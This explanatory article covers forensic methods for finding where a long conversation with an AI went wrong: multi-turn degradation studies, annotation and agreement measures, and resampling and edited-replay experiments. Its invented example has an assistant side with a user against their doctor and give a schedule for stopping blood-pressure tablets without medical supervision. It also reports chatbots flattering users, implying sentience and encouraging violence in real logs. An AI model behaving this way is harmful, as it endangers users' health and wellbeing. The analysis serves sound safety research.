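# Forensic methods for locating where a long conversation with an AI went wrong

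## What it means to locate a fault in a conversation

When a conversation with an AI assistant ends in harm, forensic analysis is the attempt to work out which earlier messages led to it. An investigator may want the answer to explain an incident, a court to decide who is liable, and a developer to correct the model. The harmful reply is usually easy to find, but the messages that made it likely can be much earlier in the conversation and may look harmless.

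A *turn* is one message from the user or the assistant. A user's message and the reply to it form an *exchange*. The *transcript* is the recorded sequence of turns.

### How a reply depends on earlier turns

A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment (a *token*) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply ends. Because each draw involves chance, the same question can get different replies. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software is supposed to take the most probable token every time.

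For each new reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, including the assistant's own earlier replies. All the text the model reads before it writes is called the *context*. The context may also include the developer's standing instructions, notes stored from previous chats and web search results, any of which a transcript may leave out.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, put the process in one line:

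mᵢ ∼ π( · | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the user's latest message, t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ are the earlier exchanges, and π is the model. The reply mᵢ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on all of these. It then becomes part of tᵢ, so mᵢ and any mistake it contains are part of the input for every later reply.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real chat logs of an earlier reply causing a later error. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and three exchanges later asked to use a different method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code that did not belong in the new code, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code. However, a model could answer about 36% of the later requests in the same logs from the current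 message alone, so parts of a long transcript may have no bearing on how it ended.

### The sharded-conversation experiments

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of what happens when a task arrives in pieces. They split instructions from existing tests into "shards", small pieces that together carry the same information. One was a school maths problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready. The hourly rate, the target and the melting each come in a separate shard. A model that answers before it receives the shard about melting will get three hours instead of the correct five.

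The researchers compared three conditions. In the "full" condition, the model received the original instruction in one message. In the "sharded" condition, a second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction, or shard, per message. In the "concat" condition, which served as a control, the model received all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. The researchers tested fifteen models on about 600 instructions across six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, maths and summaries. They ran each combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

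Every model scored lower on every task in the sharded condition than in the full one, by an average of 39% of the full score. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. Scores in the concat condition averaged 95.1% of the full ones, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

For locating a fault, the spread of the results matters more than the average. Laban and colleagues measured a model's aptitude by its score in the best tenth of runs, and its unreliability by the gap between the best and worst tenths. Aptitude fell by 16% from the full to the sharded condition, while unreliability rose by 112%. On the same instruction, the best and worst runs were about 50 points apart. Two conversations with the same model, the same opening request and the same facts to come can therefore end differently, one succeeding and the other failing.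 Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of around 30 points, which the researchers attributed to tiny early differences, as small as one token, that cascade through the later turns.

Adding a final message that restated every shard raised GPT-4o's score on sharded conversations from 59.1 to 76.6 across four of the tasks. The same shards, listed in one message with no conversation before it, scored 90.9. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the remaining gap points to the earlier conversation, which was still in the context.

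Models seem to go wrong partly because they answer too soon. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the same paper, sorted the programming and maths conversations by when the model first offered a complete answer. The average score was 30.9 when that answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not control when the models answered, and a confusing instruction could cause both an early answer and a wrong one.

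The experiments were limited to simulated users and tasks with answers that a program could score, and the researchers describe the set-up as a stress test. The models are also old by now. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) mention this concern in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* but judge that the conclusions still apply to leading models.

Newer figures mostly support the earlier findings. The Decoder reported in February 2026 (*Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*) that Laban's team had repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the sharded tasks on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between full and sharded scores was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5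 and 0.224 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. These gaps are differences in score, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages above. Grok 4.5 had the best score on full instructions but not the smallest gap, which suggests that a model's performance on a single message poorly predicts its performance over several.

Tests of other designs also find losses, though the cause is less certain. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a set of medical dialogues from real patients' questions, GPT-5 dropped from 75.2 points out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 afterwards, but the follow-up questions may have been harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. The scoring left out some evidence from earlier in the dialogue, which could account for part of the fall. *TURNWISE* (Graf,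 Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison. It kept the final request fixed, put related but unnecessary exchanges in front of it, and had a judge model (a language model that scores text) compare the tested model's reply with its reply to the request alone. A win rate of 50% would mean no loss. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6% and GPT-5 Chat 40.2%.

Researchers disagree about what causes the drop. Laban and colleagues blame unreliable models, whereas *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. The drop is not inevitable. Chen and colleagues trained five small models to wait for missing information and then answer as if they had received it all in a single message. The models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message scores on sharded maths problems.

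None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a wrong reply that stays in the context. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Pigeonholing*. They deliberately put a wrong answer into the context, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier reply, and compared the results with those from a clean context. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of their performance in maths and 40% in coding. As the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, performance fell by at least another 14%. No user in these tests pointed out the error, and a real user who trusts the assistant might not either.

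### An invented conversation and four questions

A wrong sum is easier to trace than bad advice. Consider an invented conversation of ten exchanges about a prescribed medicine.

A user has taken a daily tablet for high blood pressure for six weeks and doubts that it is necessary. In its first two replies, which are sound, the assistant explains what the medicine does and, when the user mentions feeling tired, suggests telling the doctor. In message 3 the user complains that the doctor rushed the appointment and did not listen. In reply 3 the assistant treats this complaint as fact and stops advising the user to go back to the doctor. In reply 4 it lists reasons why a diagnosis can be wrong, but none why this one might be right. The user then asks whether the doctor has made a mistake, and in reply 5 the assistant says that, going by the user's description, the doctor probably has.

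Exchange 6 is about diet. In message 7 the user mentions skipping the tablets for two days and feeling a pounding heart. In reply 7 the assistant takes the pounding heart as a sign that the medicine does not suit the user, although it could equally be an effect of stopping suddenly. Exchange 8 covers how people in general come off such medicines, and in exchange 9 the user reports cancelling the next appointment. In reply 10, at the user's request, the assistant gives a week-by-week schedule for stopping, with no doctor involved.

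Where did it go wrong? The question runs together at least four others.

One way to locate a fault is to find the *first visible failure*, the earliest turn that a reader can recognise as harmful or wrong. Someone checking the transcript for dangerous advice would probably stop at reply 10, because reply 5 could pass for a frank opinion in answer to a direct question. A pharmacist might well stop at reply 5, so the answer depends partly on who is reading.

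A stricter question is when the assistant first departed from good conduct. It did so in reply 3, when it accepted one side of the story and dropped its earlier advice. Finding this turn requires a standard for judging the replies, such as the developer's published rules or the norms of medical advice. Reply 3 also began the assistant's *drift*, a change over a conversation away from how it behaved, or was meant to behave, at the start.

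A third question is what caused the ending. The *decisive turn* is the one that, if changed, would have made the harmful outcome much less likely. Suppose it is reply 5 here, because the user and the assistant both treat the doctor's mistake as fact in all their later messages. Li and colleagues use a method called Turn Surgery, which replaces one reply at a time. They point out that the step where a failure shows may not be the one that most affected the result.

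A fault can also be located at the turn where someone should have intervened. In this conversation the best candidate is exchange 7, where the user reports a worrying symptom after skipping doses. Whoever was in a position to act, whether the assistant, an automatic monitor or a member of the company's staff, then had a clear warning and did not need to know how the conversation would end. The warning came in the user's message, which was not misconduct by anyone. Measuring causes cannot settle what counts as a good enough reason to step in, because that is a question about duties.

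The answers are reply 10, reply 3, reply 5 and exchange 7. Two people can agree on every fact about the conversation and still disagree about where it went wrong, because they are answering different questions.

### When a turn matters

Of the four questions, only the one about the decisive turn needs experiments. It rests on a counterfactual idea, that a turn mattered if changing it would have changed how likely the outcome was.

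The words "how likely" are needed because replies involve chance. If someone changed reply 5 in the medicine conversation, reran it once and got no schedule, that would prove little, because the schedule might have failed to appear even without the change. They would have to compare how often a schedule appears over many reruns with and without the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 fresh continuations end in a schedule when reply 5 is left as it was. Replacing it with a reply saying that nobody can judge a diagnosis from a chat lowers the number to 20. Changing only reply 3 lowers it to 70, because the user still goes on to ask about the doctor's mistake. In this example, reply 5 had a much larger effect than reply 3, even though reply 3 was the first lapse.

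Reply 10 passes the test trivially, because a refusal there would have removed the schedule, so the informative comparisons involve earlier turns. A turn can also affect the outcome without being a fault. If the user had never mentioned the rushed appointment, the conversation might have ended differently, but mentioning it was not a mistake.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a task simple enough to control fully. In each exchange, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth exchange. Accuracy had dropped somewhat by then even with an error-free history, so length also lowered accuracy. Larger models were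 just as susceptible to their own errors, but models that reason step by step before answering were not affected.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Laban and colleagues' finding that two such reasoning models lost as much performance in sharded conversations as the other models did. The difference is most likely because the adding task gives the model everything it needs to recompute the total, whereas a sharded instruction leads the model to guess what is still missing. How far an early error persists evidently depends on the task as well as the model, so one cannot assume that it will persist in a given case.

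Methods for finding the turns that led to harm supply different kinds of evidence. People or judge models can mark up a transcript, including the real chat logs of users who came to harm, and identify a lapse against a standard, but their claim that the lapse caused the outcome remains an opinion. Scores for how strongly a reply depends on earlier text, and measurements of the model's internal state, can show where to look, but they mostly supply statistical associations, like the link between early answers and low scores in the sharded conversations. Some of the scores come from deleting text and observing the change, which makes them small experiments. Replaying the conversation with a turn changed gives the most direct evidence that the turn mattered, because it measures the effect of an intervention. The result holds only for the particular change the investigator made, and it depends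 on what the replay assumes the user would have written next.

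## Marking transcripts by hand and with model annotators

The most direct way to find where a conversation went wrong is to read it and mark the turns that fit a definition of going wrong. Researchers call this annotation. People can do it, or a language model can when the transcript is too long for people to read. Annotation best suits two of the four questions, where the first visible failure was and where the assistant first departed from good conduct, because both require judging what a message contains. The answers depend heavily on choices researchers make before anyone starts reading.

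### How an annotation protocol works

Researchers first decide what to label. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, labelled individual turns and allowed several labels on each. *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, by Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, describes a 2015 contest to build software that notices when a chat is failing. Only the system's turns were labelled. In the paper's example, the system says that it is nice to go shopping alone and, two replies later, that it is fun to go with somebody. A label for the whole conversation would be easier to agree on, but it would not show where the conversation went wrong.

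The next step is to write a codebook, a list of labels (*codes*) with a definition and examples for each. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of their codes marks messages that ascribe "grand significance" to the user or the user's ideas. It covers claims of historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, but not ordinary compliments. Researchers usually try a codebook on a few transcripts, compare their labels and rewrite the definitions that led to disagreement. The companion study did this in two rounds, on five transcripts.

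That study also required annotators to label a user's distress as harm only if the dialogue linked it to the AI, which excluded problems elsewhere in life that the user merely mentioned. Under such a rule, the tiredness in the medicine conversation would not count, since nothing connects it to the assistant. The pounding heart is harder to label, because the user skipped the tablets after the assistant had cast doubt on the diagnosis. The label therefore depends partly on the annotator's opinion about what caused the distress.

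Annotators also need to see some of the surrounding conversation, but how much to show them is a compromise. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, studied disputes between Wikipedia editors that began politely and ended in a personal attack. In a trial, their annotators complained that full conversations were too difficult to work through, so the researchers cut the conversations into three-comment snippets for one of the tasks. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) went further and had a judge model score each exchange alone, so that a change in the score would reflect a change in the chatbot's behaviour and not the growing length of the text. The researchers acknowledge that such scores cannot capture how earlier turns alter the meaning of later ones. In the medicine conversation, an annotator who saw only reply 10 and the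 three messages before it would learn that the user had cancelled an appointment, but not that the user's heart had been pounding.

Researchers also decide whether to hide a conversation's ending from annotators, which is a form of blinding. Zhang and colleagues split the work into two jobs. In the first, crowd workers read a whole conversation and judged whether its last comment was a personal attack. In the second, workers judged whether the earlier comments were civil. For this second job, the researchers removed the attack and mixed in snippets from conversations that stayed civil throughout, so the ending could not influence the workers' judgements.

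Finally, several people label the same material independently. Three annotators per item is common, but the breakdown contest used 30 for each system turn in its test data because its organisers expected people to disagree.

### Measuring and settling disagreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which annotators gave the same label, but it can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose two people each mark 5 of 100 turns as harmful, choosing at random. They will still agree on about 90 turns, nearly all of them unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

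κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For example, Moore and colleagues checked a model annotator's labels against those of people. The model marked 10 of 20 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts. The majority of the human annotators marked 8 of those 10 and none of the others. The model and the human majority therefore agreed on 18 of the 20 messages, so pₒ is 0.90. The model labeled 50% of the messages "yes", and the human majority labeled 40% "yes". By chance, they would agree on "yes" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of cases and on "no" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

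Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. Three people labelled each of the same 20 messages. They were unanimous on 18 (6 yes, 12 no) and split two to one for "yes" on the other 2. A unanimous message scores 1, and a split one scores 1/3 because only one of the three pairs agrees. The average score is 0.933. Of the 60 individual labels, 22 were "yes", a proportion of 0.367, so chance agreement is 0.367² + 0.633² = 0.536. Kappa is 0.856.

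Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree, if a label is rare. For the code about dismissing counterevidence, the three annotators were unanimous on 16 of 20 messages, yet kappa was −0.07. Almost every label was "no", so chance would have produced about as much agreement. This matters for locating faults because most turns in a long conversation are usually harmless. A report on annotation should therefore give each label's frequency alongside its kappa.

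Low agreement can also mean that the question has no single answer. In the breakdown contest, annotators chose between "not a breakdown", "possible breakdown" and "breakdown". Fleiss' kappa was 0.28 among researchers and about 0.20 among members of the public. Merging the two breakdown labels raised kappa to 0.40 and 0.27. Higashinaka and colleagues responded by keeping the distribution of labels for each turn and scoring software partly on how well it predicted that distribution. Later users of the data have sometimes simplified the labels. For example, *ChatChecker* (2025) merged the two breakdown labels and took the majority view when it tested a language model as a breakdown detector.

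When researchers need one label per item, they have to settle disagreements between annotators, a step known as adjudication. Zhang and colleagues counted a conversation as containing a personal attack only if all three annotators saw one, and 435 of 3,218 candidates passed. This rule removed ambiguous cases but also missed subtle ones. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), a study for the health company Sword Health, labeled a conversation as risky if even one psychologist was concerned, because missing a suicidal user is worse than a false alarm. When the study tried a majority rule on the same conversations, the share of the same detector's warnings about harm to others that counted as correct fell from 84% to 55%.

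### Moore and colleagues' study of delusional conversations

The largest published annotation of real harmful conversations shows the benefits and errors of using a model annotator. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 users, some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. Most were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are.

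The researchers began by reading the logs and drafting 53 candidate codes. Over three rounds, they labelled samples, compared their labels with a model's and revised the definitions, ending with 28 codes. These cover flattery, romantic and friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health and talk of harm. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then read every message together with the three before it. It scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted each code that applied to that speaker. The researchers counted a code as present if it scored 7 or above, or 9 or above for the codes about harm and a few others.

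By this count, an average of 37.5% of the chatbot's messages to a participant attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2% implied that the chatbot was sentient. Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages.

To check the labels, the researchers drew 20 messages per code, 560 in all. The model had marked half of them, and the other half were random. Three people labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. Agreement among the people was 0.613 (Fleiss' kappa), and agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.566 (Cohen's kappa). On these figures, the model looks almost as good as another person.

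The model did worse on the random half of the sample, which is more like the logs. The human majority found that 25 messages in this half fitted the code in question. The model marked 19 of them, but also 30 that the humans rejected. If that pattern holds across the logs, many of the headline percentages are too high. The overall kappas also hide large differences between codes. Agreement between the model and humans was 0.90 for messages in which the user expresses isolation, but 0.03 for those in which the chatbot expresses friendly attachment. The humans barely agreed with each other on that second code (0.11), so its definition is probably as much at fault as the model. All of these values are rough because there were only 20 messages per code.

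An agreement figure applies only to the annotator it was measured on. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reused 16 of the codes to test newer chatbots and quoted the same 0.566, even though it used a different judge model, GPT-5.1, and showed it all the earlier messages in each excerpt instead of three.

For the two most sensitive codes, two of the researchers read every message the model had marked. They upheld 69 of 81 labels for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, so nearly two in five of the violence labels were wrong. Because they reviewed only marked messages, they could not find ones the model had missed, such as those in which a user referred to suicide by a euphemism.

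The chatbots' replies to these messages did not get the same full review. A figure in the paper shows the chatbot encouraging violence after 33.3% of the violent messages and discouraging it after 16.7%, but the main text gives 17% for encouragement. Moore and colleagues' summary on the project's website repeats the figure's numbers, so the main text most likely gives the discouragement rate by mistake. The 33.3% is also uncertain, because in the check of 560 messages, people agreed with the model on only three of the ten it had marked as facilitating violence.

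### Why codes that predict long conversations may not cause them

Moore and colleagues also examined which messages tend to precede a long stretch of further conversation. For each code, they fitted this equation:

log(Rₜ) = β₀ + β₁Cₜ + β₂Fₜ + εₜ

Rₜ is the number of messages left after message t. Cₜ is 1 if that message has the code and 0 otherwise, Fₜ is the fraction of the conversation already past, and εₜ is the error term. e raised to the power β₁ is the ratio of the expected remaining length with the code to the expected remaining length without it, at the same relative position. For romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the ratio was more than 2.

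Romantic messages may keep people talking, but a lonely user might both invite romance and talk for longer, and the equation includes nothing about the user. The researchers widened their error margins to allow for similarity between messages from the same person. This gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty but does not control for differences between people.

Length could also influence romance, rather than the reverse. Suppose romantic messages appear only after the hundredth message and have no effect on anyone. Halfway through a 14-message conversation, the median length in these logs, seven messages remain and none has been romantic, while halfway through a 1,000-message conversation, 500 remain and some earlier ones may have been romantic. Romantic messages would then predict a long remainder only because short conversations never reach them. Including Fₜ does not solve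 this, since both conversations are at their halfway point.

*DelusionEval* provides some evidence for this reverse influence. It gave chatbots real conversation histories of different lengths and scored the next reply. It estimated that 100 extra earlier messages raised the rate of romantic and other relationship messages by about 6 percentage points, even after allowing for how often the assistant had already written such messages. Part of the link between romance and length therefore probably comes from length itself.

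Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations, but their conclusion also says that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, a causal claim that their equation doesn't support. Long conversations also aren't necessarily harmful. All 19 participants came from harmful cases, so the study cannot compare their romantic messages with those of people who weren't harmed.

### Finding the turn where the trouble began

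Codes for single messages can show what a conversation contained without showing when it went wrong. Many of Moore and colleagues' codes require something explicit in the text. In the medicine conversation, reply 3 went wrong partly because it left out the earlier advice to see the doctor, and none of the 28 codes covers an omission like that. The code for positive affirmation might apply to reply 3, but it is too common to identify a turning point, since an average of 65% of a participant's chatbot messages carried it.

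Taking the first marked message as the onset is also risky, because a single false mark can make the date too early. Suppose an annotator wrongly marks 5% of harmless messages, independently of one another. If 20 harmless messages come before the real onset, the chance of at least one false mark among them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the annotator would date the onset too early in most such conversations. In the random half of Moore and colleagues' check, the model wrongly marked about 12% of harmless messages.

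Short conversations make the task easier. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns. It labels every turn and keeps conversations that start without a violation but contain one later. The labels identify the first visible failure under the test's rules, but they don't show whether an earlier, acceptable turn led to it.

Areias and colleagues came closest to asking annotators when danger began. Five licensed psychologists annotated 662 simulated mental-health chats, with three or five reading each one. They labelled every user message as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others, based on the conversation up to that point. Each psychologist's onset point was the first message they marked as risky.

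The psychologists agreed more on whether there was a risk than on when it started. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for single messages. In the 426 conversations where at least two psychologists saw a risk, they placed its onset at the same message in 61.3% of cases, one turn apart in 13.4% and two or more turns apart in 25.4%. A gap of two or more turns is considerable, since a typical chat had only about 13. The company's automatic detector also did better on whole conversations, catching 92% of the risky ones but only 57% of the risky messages.

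Real conversations may well be harder to mark, because the simulated users were language models playing patients from a written profile. The psychologists were also marking when the *user* was first at risk. In the medicine conversation, that would be message 7, where the pounding heart appears, four exchanges after the assistant's first lapse. To locate the lapse itself, an investigator would need annotators to label the assistant's replies in the same way. Even then, the level of agreement suggests reporting a range of turns, or how many annotators chose each turn, instead of a single turn.

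### How knowing the ending affects annotators

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An annotator who has already read the tapering schedule in reply 10 may see the complaint about a rushed appointment in message 3 as an obvious warning. Many people complain about their doctors and come to no harm, but an annotator who reads only conversations that ended badly won't see those cases.

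Zhang and colleagues tested how well readers can foresee a personal attack. They showed volunteers the first comment and reply from two Wikipedia discussions and asked which one later ended in an attack. The majority of three volunteers chose correctly in 72% of 100 pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so some early signs were real but not fully reliable. The test does not measure hindsight bias, because it had no comparison group who knew the endings. A similar test could check a claim that the warning signs were plain, by showing new readers only the opening turns, alongside those of similar conversations that ended well, and seeing whether they can tell them apart.

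If every annotator knows how the conversation ended, they may all pick the same early turn for the same bad reason. Kappa will then be high, so agreement statistics can't rule out this error.

Whether annotators should see how the conversation ended depends on the question. To find the decisive turn, they need to know the outcome it led to. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) gives a model annotator the whole conversation, tells it which turn was the failure and asks which earlier turns supplied material for it. This is a reasonable way to trace where a harmful reply got its details, but it cannot show that anyone should have spotted those turns at the time, which is what matters when judging whether the assistant behaved badly or somebody should have stepped in.

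For those judgements, annotators should commit to a label for each turn before they see the next. Instructions can also help. In its prompt, *Calling the Bluff* (2026) instructs the model annotator not to predict the type or severity of the final harm, to give exact quotations as evidence, and to abstain when the conversation so far is insufficient.

Hiding the ending from a model is easier than hiding it from a person, because software can cut the transcript after each turn and start a new session each time. In a famous case, though, the model's training data may include news reports of the ending.

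## Replaying a conversation with one turn changed

An annotator can identify a reply that broke a standard, but finding out whether the conversation would have ended differently without it takes an experiment. There are two main kinds. In *resampling*, an investigator cuts the conversation off at some point and generates many new continuations. In *edited replay*, the investigator replaces one turn with other text, keeps the user's later messages unchanged, and has the model regenerate its later replies. Both require the original model with its original instructions and settings, and the model may be unavailable if the company has retired it.

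### Resampling from each point

A *prefix* is the conversation up to a chosen point. One prefix can lead to many endings, and the share of continuations that end in harm estimates how likely harm was at that point. The effect of a turn is the difference between the probability just after it and the probability just before it:

Δₜ = P(harm | hₜ) − P(harm | hₜ₋₁)

Here hₜ is the prefix that ends with turn t. If 11 of 20 continuations from hₜ end in harm, compared with 3 of 20 from hₜ₋₁, the estimated effect of turn t is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40.

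The real user isn't there to answer the assistant's new replies, so another language model usually plays the user. The estimates then reflect the behavior of both the assistant and the simulated user, and a different simulated user could change them.

This example uses a new set of invented figures for the medicine conversation. Harm here means that the assistant gives a schedule for stopping the tablets with no doctor involved.

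| Point in the conversation | Probability of harm | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | |
| After exchange 4 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| After user message 5 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| After reply 5 | 0.55 | +0.40 |
| Just before reply 10 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| After reply 10 | 1.00 | +0.40 |

The changes add up to 0.95, the full rise from 0.05 to 1. Together, the first four exchanges, including the lapse in reply 3, added only 0.05. Reply 5, which says the doctor has probably made a mistake, added 0.40.

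Reply 10 added just as much, but it is the harmful reply itself, so it always makes up the rest of the rise to 100%. Before that reply, the model would already have given a schedule in 60% of draws.

The formula compares a reply with what the model would typically have written at the same point. The 0.15 before reply 5 is an average over all the replies the model might have given, and most of them must have been much safer. If the model had nearly always told users in this position that the doctor was wrong, the probability before reply 5 would already have been close to 0.55, and the effect of reply 5 would have been close to zero, although the reply was just as bad. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about mathematical reasoning: a step can be necessary for the answer and still have no measured effect, because the model would have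 reached the answer anyway. A small effect can therefore mean either that a turn was harmless or that the model usually makes the same mistake.

### Where resampling comes from

The method grew out of research on the written working of reasoning models. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to single sentences. They chose ten hard maths questions that a small reasoning model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time, and recorded one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations and looked at how the final answers changed.

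A sentence can seem unimportant just because the model writes much the same thing again when it gets another chance. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only the continuations in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the old one:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Sᵢ is the original sentence, and Tᵢ is the sentence the model wrote to replace it. A is the final answer when Sᵢ is kept, and A′ is the final answer when Tᵢ replaces it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if A and A′ have the same distribution and grows as their distributions become more different.

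A model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, fell steadily. The share jumped at sentence 13, where the model set about converting the number to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, did not show the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation.

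Across the 20 solutions, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work tended to matter more than sentences that carried out calculations. In conversations, the turn that sets the direction may well matter more than the turns that carry it out, but these solutions were to maths problems and involved no user.

The divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made the outcome better or worse. For a yes-or-no outcome, the plain difference in the first formula is easier to interpret. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to study how a model decides whether to interview a job candidate.

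An investigator who redraws one reply, lets the conversation run on, and compares the rate of harm with what actually happened will get the wrong answer, because every later reply is redrawn too. In the medicine conversation, redrawing reply 1 would also redraw replies 5 and 10. The probability of harm would fall from 1 to about 0.05, which makes reply 1 look like the most important reply even though it is blameless.

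*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem in AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. To solve it, Shah blames the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome by more than chance would. In the medicine conversation that would be reply 10, where a redraw avoids the schedule 40% of the time. This method correctly identifies the last chance to avoid the harm, but it doesn't show how the conversation reached that point, whereas comparing neighbouring points, as in the table, does. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples with a known cause.

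### Replacing one turn

Edited replay compares a reply with one particular alternative. For a reply aₜ, the effect is

Eₜ = P(harm | hₜ₋₁, aₜ, U) − P(harm | hₜ₋₁, N, U)

N is the text that replaces the reply, and U is the user's later messages, exactly as recorded. In both cases, the model writes all its later replies again. Reusing the user's messages means nobody has to simulate the user, but it leaves out how the user would have reacted to the change.

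Investigators measure the effect of changing a turn against *placebo replays*, in which they regenerate the later replies without changing anything. Suppose the recorded conversation ended in a schedule. When the investigator replaces reply 5 with the single word "Acknowledged", 30 of 100 replays still end in a schedule, compared with 65 of 100 placebo replays. The effect is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. Comparing the edited replays with the recorded ending would instead give 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and half of that would come from regenerating the replies rather than from the edit.

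The placebo rate of 0.65 is higher than the 0.55 in the table, although both start from the same point. This is because the recorded user went on to skip tablets, cancel an appointment and ask for a schedule, and a simulated user might have done none of those things.

A placebo is still needed when the temperature is set to zero. Shah notes that the output of hosted models varies even at that setting, because of rounding in the arithmetic and because a computer may process a request together with a different number of others each time. A model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed can produce exactly the same output again.

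Placebo replays also test whether the investigator has rebuilt the original situation. If the harmful ending never recurs in 100 of them, it may have been a rare outcome, or the replays may lack something the model was given at the time, such as the developer's instructions or a note stored from an earlier chat. The replays alone can't show which explanation is right.

Exact replay is harder with real software than in a simulation. *PivotOPD* (2026) reproduced the recorded outcome of all 420 agent runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), Shen, Tang and colleagues re-executed the commands from 94 recorded runs of coding agents and could reconstruct only 70. They dropped the others because those runs printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens.

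Replays can also match one another without matching the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated task at 24 points, restored each save five times and let the task continue. The task used no language model, but its tools failed at random. The five copies matched one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

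The saved copies had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. The final result was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who uses replay to explain a failure should report how often unedited replays match the original. For a conversation, the most likely omissions are instructions, stored notes and search results that aren't in the transcript.

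### How many replays it takes

A rate based on 20 continuations is rough. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value by chance, and for the difference between two rates with n samples each it is

SE = √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n ]

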